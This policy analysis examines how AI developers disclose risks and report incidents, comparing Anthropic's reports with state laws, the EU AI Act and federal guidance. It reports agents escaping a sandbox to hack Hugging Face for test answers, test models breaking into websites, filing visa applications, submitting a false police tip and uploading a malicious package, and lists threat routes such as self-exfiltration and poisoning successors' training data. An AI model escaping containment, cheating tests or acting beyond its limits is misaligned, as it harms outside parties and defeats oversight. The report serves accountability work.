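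Anthropic's risk assessment analysed three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. For misalignment, it listed eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company. Such a list also lets readers see what is missing. Mowshowitz thought it odd to leave cyber risks out of the main threats. He also objected that the misalignment analysis considers only intentional harm, when much of the damage in OpenAI's escape was incidental. Leaving out unintended harm is a serious omission, because an agent could break into a hospital's network while simply trying to finish a task.

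**Evidence of capability.** Test scores are easier to interpret beside those of earlier models. In a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. On the company's index of general capability, however, Model 2 led by only 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equated to about a month of progress. He suspected that the index understated Model 2's capability, because Anthropic had built the model for internal work without many general skills. He could make that argument only because Anthropic had published both results. The choice of evidence also matters. Anthropic's February report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff for its case on automated research, and the independent evaluator METR judged that case inadequate in its *Review of "Risks from automated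 R&D"*.

A report should state what each safeguard is meant to stop, how the developer tested it and when it failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month failure that Anthropic disclosed in August. The company also argued that its monitoring would probably have caught a model that misbehaved across many situations, but Mowshowitz doubted this. In one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

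**The remaining risk** is the danger left after safeguards are applied. Anthropic raised its estimate for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Such labels help readers follow one company over time, but another developer's "low" may mean something different. Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's decision to discuss both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, which is the risk they add to that from other developers' models. A report that gave only the marginal risk could make a model look safe just because competing models were dangerous.

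Anthropic's reasoning on misalignment depends heavily on the claim that its models are poor at doing harmful things covertly. The company acknowledged that this claim could be wrong, and that several of its other claims would then fail. An overseer can use such an admission to decide which assumption to test first. Anthropic's argument pointed to a "very low" risk, but the company settled on "low" because it was less sure than before. Mowshowitz complained, though, that in several places Anthropic conceded an objection without changing its conclusion.

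**Redactions.** Anthropic's policy commits it to note each redaction in the public version of a report and to try to give a brief reason. The policy also has a useful test for excessive redaction, which is whether someone who reads only the public version could meaningfully judge if they agree with the conclusions. An outside reviewer who has seen the redacted passages can best apply that test. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested such a review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote.

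A developer writing its own report could work through the same list, and should also say whether its thresholds have changed since the last edition. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz worried that the revised wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model might help someone develop these weapons.

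### Reports at release and reports on a schedule

Developers publish release reports when customers are deciding whether to use a model, and each report describes that particular model. But the launch date leaves little time for checking. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) came out on 7 April. The next day, the company removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. In June, it published the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which gave the alignment risk as "low" in the executive summary but "very low" in the body. The company corrected the summary on 25 June.

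Scheduled reports can cover models that a company never releases, which have no launch to prompt a report. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so the public learned about it from the scheduled report in August. Scheduled reports are also better suited to problems that affect the whole company. Anthropic explained in its February report that its risk reports go beyond its system cards by examining security controls and deployment safeguards as well as the models. A gap in the filters on contractors' chats, for example, is easier to explain in a risk report than in a document about one product.

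The main weakness of scheduled reporting is delay. Anthropic's August report covered the period to 15 July and came out on 14 August, just within the 30 days that the company's policy allows. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems on 16 July, the day after that period ended. A risk report can include later events, but Anthropic does not promise a complete account of them.

The two kinds of report can also give different risk ratings for a while. The corrected June system card rated the alignment risk "very low", and seven weeks later the August report raised it to "low". The next release report, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), used the new rating and cited the August analysis. It is sensible to combine them this way, with the scheduled report assessing the company's safeguards and internal models once and each release report explaining what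 the new model changes.

Overseers also need updates between scheduled reports when a developer begins using a more dangerous model internally. California's summaries do not guarantee this, since the developer can wait for the next quarter. Anthropic's 30-day rule comes closer, but the company decides when it applies. A stronger rule would require a short notice within days of the first internal use and a full analysis later.

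### How much developers disclose

Published surveys suggest that disclosure has been poor and, by one measure, has worsened. The 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cited was the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers publish against 100 indicators. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall does not entirely reflect greater secrecy, because the researchers also changed some indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index also covers subjects well beyond severe risk, such as training data.

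In *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tabulated which dangerous abilities each AI company had tested for and how much of its method the company had published. In cybersecurity, one company described the test environment, the software tools it gave the model and the baseline scores, while another described its threat modelling and how it had built its challenges. The institute used such evidence in its AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts graded eight companies in December 2025. The highest overall grade was C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, though the grades reflect safety practices as well as disclosure.

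*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with companies' public documents. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. This suggests that some developers had already promised much of what the Code asks for, though a passage in a policy does not prove that the company follows it.

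### Disclosure to investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must also describe their risks to investors. Anthropic's S-1, the registration document for its planned listing, devotes 90 pages to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company warns in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) presents this warning alongside the usual business ones.

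The length of the risk disclosures in an S-1 is a poor guide to how much an overseer can learn from them. Investors want to know what could reduce the value of their shares, and a company has good legal reasons to mention every danger it can think of. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. A warning that a catastrophe is possible leaves out most of what a risk report should contain, such as how likely the company thinks the catastrophe is and how well its safeguards performed.

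The amended filing of 10 November was more informative. In it, Anthropic said it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and automated research could plausibly explain the doubling. Anthropic said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

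That statement matters to overseers as well as shareholders. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report on a model past this threshold if the public version is significantly redacted. The announcement came three months after the August risk report, so an overseer who waited for the next scheduled report could have learned of it as late as February 2027.

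## Noticing an incident and keeping the records

A developer can report an incident only after someone has noticed it. In two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, noticing the problem took longer than everything that followed.

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model under test filed unfinished visa applications on the State Department's live website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered them in late September and told the department on 8 October.

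The other was the false tip to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

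Anthropic published its account of both episodes on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In the ranges below, "late September" means 21 to 30 September, and the May and August dates could be any day of the month.

| Episode | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa application in May | 113–152 days | 8–17 days | 1 day |
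| Visa applications in August | 21–60 days | 8–17 days | 1 day |
| Philadelphia tip | 65–74 days | 7–16 days | 2 days |

The Philadelphia police criticised the delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which Hoefer reports as roughly two months. The full delay was 81 days, and detection accounted for at least 80% of it. The White House task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the police would still have waited more than nine weeks if Anthropic had told them on the day it found the tip. Slow detection can also let an incident recur. If Anthropic had noticed the visa application in May, it might have fixed the test before the model filed 19 more applications.

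Anthropic contacted the Philadelphia police on a Wednesday, when it already planned to release its report that Friday, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That left the police two days to check their own records before publication.

The date of detection can be disputed. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress, OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams saw models communicating without authorisation in late May, but that nobody escalated its significance. A developer should therefore record both when an employee first saw the warning signs and when someone with authority recognised a possible incident. In their guidance on control incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting indicators, criteria and severity scores in advance. Staff can then escalate an odd event without first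 working out whether it matters.

### How incidents come to light

Internal monitoring is potentially the fastest way to notice an incident, because it can raise an alarm while the agent is still working. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during tests, Anthropic checked its new live monitors, which can block an action, against that behaviour and found that they reliably caught it. But no monitoring system catches everything, so developers need other ways to find incidents.

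A developer can search its old logs, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model read, wrote and did, and announced three break-ins on 30 July. The scan missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic found these in August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, and identified a fourth break-in, from January.

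The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic published this result on 9 September. By then its models had sent the police tip and filed all the visa applications, but the company discovered this only later that month. Anthropic considers those episodes much less severe than the break-ins, so a search for serious hacking could have missed them. An overseer who hears that a search found nothing should ask which logs it covered and what it was looking for.

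Victims sometimes notice an incident first, as Hugging Face did. They are less likely to notice an agent that uses a public form as any visitor would. The Philadelphia tip sat in the website's records as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police. The spam filter kept detectives from wasting time on the tip, but it also made the incident less likely to be discovered.

Outside evaluators can find incidents in tests they run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In such cases the evaluator may hold the best records, so a developer's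 agreement with an evaluator should say what records the evaluator must keep and how quickly it must report a problem. One evaluation partner built all the tests in which Anthropic's four break-ins happened, so agreements with contractors should include the same terms.

Researchers and journalists also reveal incidents. GovAI found that the public had learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already required incident reports. Journalists can also report details that a developer leaves out. Anthropic did not name the agencies involved in its October cases, partly at their request, but Curi and colleagues identified the State Department through one of its officials.

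### A channel for reports from outsiders

The federal agencies recommend that developers create channels for affected third parties to report control incidents. Such a channel needs to be easy to find and open to people who aren't customers, and a general customer service address is a poor substitute. The developer also needs someone who reads the reports every day and has the authority to order a log search.

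The form should ask for details that the developer can match against its logs:

- the time of the event, with the time zone
- the network address the activity came from
- any account name or email address the agent used
- the exact text it submitted or the commands it ran

People should be able to report an incident without proving that an AI agent was responsible or naming the model. The reporting channel must be secure, because a victim's logs may contain passwords or customers' data. The developer should reply even if it finds no match, so that the victim can ask another company. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend regular drills for detecting and reporting incidents. A developer could test the channel in these drills by sending a made-up report through it and timing the response.

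### Tracing an agent to its developer

Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, but the public learned whose models were responsible only when OpenAI disclosed it. A victim typically sees a network address, perhaps an account name, and a list of actions. The network address may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. In one of the incidents Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 used a disposable email address to open an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package that 15 systems installed. The owners of those systems could not have identified Anthropic from the email address.

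GovAI recommends that reporting regimes require more reliable attribution of agents. The simplest method would be for developers to send their agents' internet traffic through a fixed set of network addresses and publish the list. This fits the federal advice to route agents' network access through a monitored gateway, and it costs little. However, an address identifies only the developer, which must then work out which of perhaps thousands of agents was responsible. Websites could also use the list to block all of a developer's agents, including harmless ones.

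A more precise method is to attach an identifier and a digital signature to each request an agent sends. The website checks the signature against a key the developer has published, which makes the identifier hard to forge. If the site keeps the identifier, the developer can later use it to find the exact run in its logs. Developers and websites would have to adopt the same system, and websites would have to store the identifiers. A permanent identifier could also let websites track the person an agent works for. Developers could reduce that risk by changing the identifier for each session and keeping its link to the customer private.

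A third option is for the victim to give its evidence to an overseer, who asks every developer to search its logs for a match. This requires no change to websites, but the searches could be expensive, and the results would depend on each company's honesty and on how long it keeps its records.

None of these methods would cover every agent. Labels identify only traffic that passes through a system that applies them, and anyone can run a model with downloadable weights without such a system. The case for labels is strongest for developers' own tests and internal use, where many of the incidents of 2026 began and where there is usually no customer whose privacy a label could compromise.

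### What to preserve

According to Hoefer, the federal guidance calls for developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what agents did and keep tamper-resistant logs. To reconstruct an incident, investigators need records of the model's tool calls, which are its requests to use software such as a web browser.

| Record | What it helps investigators establish |
|---|---|
| Prompts, and the pages and files the agent read | Whether anyone instructed the agent, for example through prompt injection |
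| Actions and tool calls, with results and exact times | What the agent did, in what order and to whom |
| The model's written reasoning | How the model explained its actions at the time, though the explanation may be incomplete |
| Model version, including the weights of test versions | Which model acted, and whether it does the same when they run it again |
| Settings of the model and the test environment | Which safeguards were on, and whether the internet connection was open |
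| Access rights | Which passwords, tools and systems the agent could use, and who granted them |
| Staff decisions | Who saw a warning, when they saw it and what they did |

Without the prompts, investigators cannot tell whether an event was a control incident. In all four of Anthropic's break-ins, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access but did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. An investigator with only the list of actions would miss both facts. A summary is also a poor substitute for the full log, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

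Keeping the model lets investigators run experiments on it. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from particular points in its transcript and changed the evidence it saw to test whether it would act differently. This required both the transcript and the same version of the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the January break-in, so developers should take particular care to keep intermediate versions from training, which they may never release and might otherwise delete.

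Some good security practices can destroy evidence. The federal agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning computer systems set up for one task and then discarded. Logs stored only on those systems are lost with them, so the developer should copy the logs elsewhere while the agent is running.

GovAI recommends that reporting regimes specify which data frontier developers must preserve. It argues that voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. A legal list of required records would help because an overseer can't obtain a record the developer has deleted, even with the power to demand it. The main objections are the cost of storage, the privacy of customers whose conversations appear in the logs, and the risk that a detailed list will soon be out of date. Lawmakers could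 address that risk by naming broad categories in the statute and letting a regulator set the technical details.

### How long to keep records, and how to prevent changes

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. Six months is too short for a frontier developer's test logs. Anthropic found the January break-in in August, by which time a company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had those from January.

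Keeping every log for five years would be expensive, and keeping customers' conversations that long would be intrusive. A reasonable compromise is to keep logs of tests and internal use for at least a year or two and delete ordinary customer logs sooner. As soon as anyone suspects an incident, the developer should pause deletion of all related records, without waiting to decide whether the event is reportable.

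To prevent changes, the gateway or another separate system should write the log, and neither the agent nor the team under investigation should be able to edit it. The developer can also have software calculate a short code, called a hash, for each new entry from the entry's contents and the previous hash. If someone alters an old entry, its hash and all the later ones no longer match. A company that controlled the whole log could still recalculate every hash, so it should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as an auditor, who can later check it against the log.

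These measures reveal changes to a log, but they cannot show that the original log was complete. Outsiders' records can help check this. For example, after Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, the police found it in their website's records.

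## Deciding whether an incident must be reported

After noticing an incident, a developer has to work out whether the law requires a report. The state laws and the EU AI Act define reportable events mostly by the harm they cause, while the voluntary federal guidance defines them by what the agent did. The same event can therefore meet one definition but not another. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 easily meets the federal definition, but California officials say it did not meet theirs, and lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it in Europe.

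### Critical safety incidents in the three states

California, New York and Illinois recognise the same four categories of critical safety incident. The wording is almost identical in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed.

| Category | What must have happened | Requires actual harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of weights | Someone without authority gets into a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury | Yes |
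| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

Theft of weights or loss of control must be reported if it injures even one person, and the laws do not say how serious the injury must be. If an agent running a laboratory robot ignored a command to stop and the robot's arm broke a technician's finger, the developer would probably have to report it. The developer might argue that the agent had malfunctioned rather than escaped control, since none of the three laws defines "loss of control".

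The catastrophe category has a far higher bar because the threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the category as requiring harm on that scale. This is the natural reading, because a risk of 50 deaths has not materialised when one person dies.

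The words "single incident" could determine whether a loss exceeds the threshold. If an agent stole $1.2 billion from one bank, the loss would exceed it. If the agent stole $60 million from each of 20 banks over a year, the total would be the same, but the developer could argue that these were 20 separate incidents. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data may count. In New York, a fall in share value does not count, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate.

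An incident can qualify even if the model has not been released. The reporting forms must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use, which would make little sense if only released models counted.

New York's 2025 version of the RAISE Act set a lower bar for reporting. The earlier text from the New York State Senate made certain kinds of event reportable if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The legislature replaced that definition with California's four categories before it took effect.

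### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU's definition is in Article 3(49) of the AI Act. It begins, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, with an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", which must lead directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
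- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough to meet the EU AI Act's threshold for reporting, which is much lower than the states' threshold for a catastrophe. But the Act lists only harms that have already happened, and it has no equivalent of the states' deception category, under which a developer may have to report dangerous conduct that hurt nobody.

The list also leaves out hacking that causes none of the four harms. Two other documents cover it, though neither has the legal force of the Act.

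| Document | What it adds | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines for providers of general-purpose models | Serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches | Not binding |
| Code of Practice | A reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights | A voluntary commitment by signatories |
| Draft guidelines on Article 73 | An indirect causal link is enough; factors for judging how serious a harm is | A draft, written for high-risk systems |

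Fischer and Presta describe the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the Code's deadlines. The Code lists a serious cybersecurity breach alongside the harms in the Act, so a signatory would struggle to argue that such a breach is never reportable. A company that has not signed the Code can argue this more easily.

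Under the draft guidelines on Article 73, the Commission would treat an incident as reportable even if the AI system caused the harm indirectly. Latham & Watkins give the example of a system that produces a wrong medical analysis, which harms a patient only after a clinician acts on it. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a breach of fundamental rights must interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. For property damage, the relevant factors in the draft are the economic impact, any cultural significance and whether the damage is permanent. The AI Office may well interpret the same definition this way for general-purpose models, but the draft does not require it to.

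### Control incidents in the federal guidance

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has a broader test, which is whether an agent took significant uninstructed actions that broke its operator's limits. The incident can happen during development, testing or use.

The limits can be implicit. If an engineer asks an agent to tidy a folder of code and the agent emails a supplier to cancel a contract, it has probably exceeded the scope of its task, even though nobody wrote a rule against sending emails. Deciding which actions are "significant" is harder. The agencies leave severity scores to future work, so for now each company has to set its own threshold.

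The guidance excludes actions that an attacker directed, including through prompt injection or a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that someone deliberately trained into the model. If a saboteur adds such a trigger and the model later switches off its own monitoring, the guidance treats the action as instructed.

The exclusion applies only to the federal definition. Neither state law nor Article 3(49) has a general exception for actions that an attacker directed. If an attacker's hidden commands led an agent to injure someone, the developer would still have to check whether it owed a report to California and the AI Office.

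### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own agents were responsible.

According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a powerful unreleased model, and it had turned off the safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity. It confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. They apparently did this without human instruction.

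This was a control incident under the federal definition, but the guidance did not exist in July, so OpenAI could not have used it to decide what to do.

### Whether the attack met the states' test

The attack killed or injured no one, and the financial damage was limited. That rules out the three categories that require actual harm and leaves only deception. Arnold and Llerena examined the elements of the deception category in July and found each uncertain.

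**Deception.** The agents got around restrictions OpenAI had placed on them and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating their developer. But they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The law covers models that use deception to subvert controls. An agent that breaks out through a hole in the sandbox has subverted a control but may not have deceived anyone. If it also sends false logs to the monitoring software, it has clearly done both. A developer therefore needs to check the agent's logs for concealment as well as for the escape itself.

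**Outside the context of an evaluation.** The attack began during an evaluation but could still meet this element, because the law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get round its controls. OpenAI's test used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well agents could hack in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it was not designed to find out whether the agents would attack a real company.

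SB 53's exclusion for testing depends on the purpose of the test and applies only to the deception category. If an agent caused a death by escaping control during a test, the test's purpose would not affect whether the developer had to report it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described SB 53 as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation". A compliance team that relied on that summary would wrongly dismiss everything that goes wrong in a test.

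Arnold and Llerena think increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. The damage fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Autonomous hacking ability makes a disaster more likely, but so do most other improvements in what models can do.

There is a reasonable argument on the other side. The definition of catastrophic risk includes disasters that a model causes by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or by evading its developer's control. The agents seem to have done both, but the harm was too small to meet the definition. The law also gives no baseline for an "increased" risk. If an incident reveals a danger that the model has posed since its training, the developer's estimate of the risk goes up even though the risk has not changed.

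A developer has to report an incident only if all the elements are present, so the test is stricter than any one element alone. For example, if a lawyer thinks each of the three elements has a 60% chance of being met, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three are met is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

California officials decided that the attack did not have to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that it "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). His view is a good guide to how the office will treat similar cases, but a court could read the statute differently. The state also has other ways to get information, and its attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents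 involving its AI models*.

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, but the result would probably be the same if a similar attack happened in 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout had clearly met the three states' shared definition by the end of November.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it in Europe

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the attack, as GovAI also records, but this does not show that it was required to. A company may report an event because it is unsure what the law requires, or because it wants to keep a regulator's trust.

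The case against a duty to report is that the attack caused none of the four harms listed in Article 3(49). Nobody died or fell ill. A platform for sharing AI models is unlikely to be critical infrastructure, and the Act also requires the disruption to be irreversible. The known financial damage was small. A breach of fundamental rights would be more plausible if the agents had exposed many people's personal data, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed none. They conclude that the definition arguably does not cover the attack. On this view, the Commission cannot use non-binding guidelines to add hacking to the list.

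On the other side, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be. Guidelines from the Commission, which enforces the duty, support this conclusion. OpenAI had also signed the Code of Practice, which sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. It would be odd for a company to accept that deadline and then maintain that it never has to report cyberattacks.

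Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applied to the test. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. OpenAI could argue that it never intended a real-world test. The AI Office could reply that the exemption covers contained research, and that the agents were no longer contained when they reached Hugging Face.

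Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may apply to models a company never releases, so keeping a model in-house does not guarantee an exemption. The exemption would also be harder to claim for a model already on sale. Arnold and Llerena's description implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, while MLex calls the models unreleased. The European Union says its rules already give regulators the tools they need, but Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found legal experts who question how far those powers extend.

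The wording of the Act better supports the view that there was no duty to report, but the way the Commission is likely to enforce it favours the opposite view. Reporting was the sensible choice for a company in OpenAI's position, because the fine for failing to make a required report could reach 3% of worldwide turnover, and signatories to the Code recognise that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing".

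OpenAI has since filed a report on an event that looks even less like a serious incident. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. Hennis could not match the event to any of the four harms. On 7 September the Commission confirmed receiving the report but did not say which provision it came under.

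### Stolen weights with nobody hurt

If a spy copied the weights of a developer's best unreleased model and took them abroad, the spy could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. This could be one of the most serious events in the industry's history, even though nobody was injured and the developer still had its own copy.

Under the state laws, the developer would probably not have to report the theft. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The weights might be worth more than $1 billion, and the laws include intangible property, but the catastrophe category requires the model itself to do something harmful, and here a person stole the weights. If somebody later used the stolen model to hurt people, the developer would then have to report the theft, provided it could connect the harm to the theft.

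In Europe, a developer that has signed the Code should report the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach. One that has not signed could again argue that none of the four harms has occurred. Under the federal guidance, the theft would be a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because no agent did anything it wasn't instructed to do.

The answers change if the model copies its own weights to an outside server, which would be a control incident. If the model also hid the transfer from its developer, the incident could fall into the states' deception category too, because a copy running outside the company's control is good evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

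### Harm that several agents cause together

Legal definitions are easiest to apply when a single action by one model causes the harm. Suppose a hospital uses two agents from different developers. One schedules a test that takes the backup generator offline at 2 a.m., and the other schedules maintenance on the main power supply for the same hour. The power fails and a patient dies. Each agent did what the staff asked, and neither would have caused the death by itself.

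Under the state laws, each developer could say it never lost control of its model, so neither might report the death. The federal definition covers "one or more" agents, but it would not apply here because neither agent broke a limit. The EU's test is the most likely to require a report. Both agents led at least indirectly to a death, which is enough if the Act covers the agents or the models they run on.

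*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft Article 73 guidelines for assuming that a single system causes each incident. In Germany's fuel market, pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any explicit agreement between sellers. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems also reacted to one another, and financial markets lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes.

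The guidelines should mention such cases, although the Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" could already cover some of them. Higher fuel prices are harder to classify because they do not clearly fit any of the four harms. A repeat of the Flash Crash would not be a catastrophe under New York's law, since falling share prices don't count as damage to property.

Harm can also build up through many small steps. Fernández Ashman and her co-authors point to a state-linked cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks for the model. They think this would not clearly be reportable under the draft guidelines, because no single event caused the harm. The states' "single incident" wording creates a similar problem. State law also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software unless the model "materially"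 contributed. If ten agents each cause a tenth of the damage, it is unclear under the law whether a tenth is material.

A developer that suspects its agent was one of several involved in an event should ask the other companies for their logs before deciding that the event isn't reportable, because its own logs may show nothing wrong.

### Deciding before the facts are clear

Arnold and Llerena object that the states' test is circular. A developer must report deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but it may have to investigate to find out whether the model deceived anyone and how dangerous that makes the model. Reports are meant to give governments the information they need to understand an event, so it makes little sense to require developers to have so much of that information before they report.

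This criticism applies to some elements more than others. A developer knows from the start what its own test was designed to elicit, and it can usually find out quickly whether anyone was hurt. But finding signs of deception may take days of reading logs, and assessing catastrophic risk could take weeks. The federal definition has a similar difficulty, because ruling out prompt injection means checking everything the agent read.

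The problem is worst in California, where the deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". A developer that never finishes its analysis could say it never discovered one, which gives it a reason to investigate slowly. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the deadline also runs from when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. Illinois uses the same standard. A developer in either of these two states cannot wait for certainty, but it still needs a reasonable belief that every element is present, including the increase in catastrophic risk.

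The Code of Practice goes further for some harms. According to act legal, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused a death or disrupted critical infrastructure is enough to trigger a report. The company reports what it knows and records what is missing. The three states also let developers amend a report when they learn more, so they have little reason to delay a first report until every detail is certain.

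Whatever test applies, a developer should write down its decision the same day. The note should list each element of the test, the evidence for and against it, what is still unknown, and when the company will review the decision. If the developer decides not to report, an overseer can later use the note to check whether that was an honest judgement.

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether an event is likely to change how governments or the public understand the risks. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that show a safety or security failure. This would avoid most of the circularity, but such vague triggers would produce inconsistent reports. Two companies could have the same accident, and one might not report it because its staff had predicted it. Officials could not then tell whether a company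 with few reports was safer or just read the rule more narrowly. Arnold and Llerena partly anticipate this, since they want regulators to have the power to refine the rules.

A reporting trigger can be both early and precise if it is based on events that staff can observe directly, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test or entering another organisation's systems without permission. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face without first deciding whether its agents had deceived it.

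## Near misses and events below the legal threshold

When an event falls below the legal thresholds, the developer decides whether to tell any overseer. Fischer and Presta say this is usually the case for AI breakouts in the United States.

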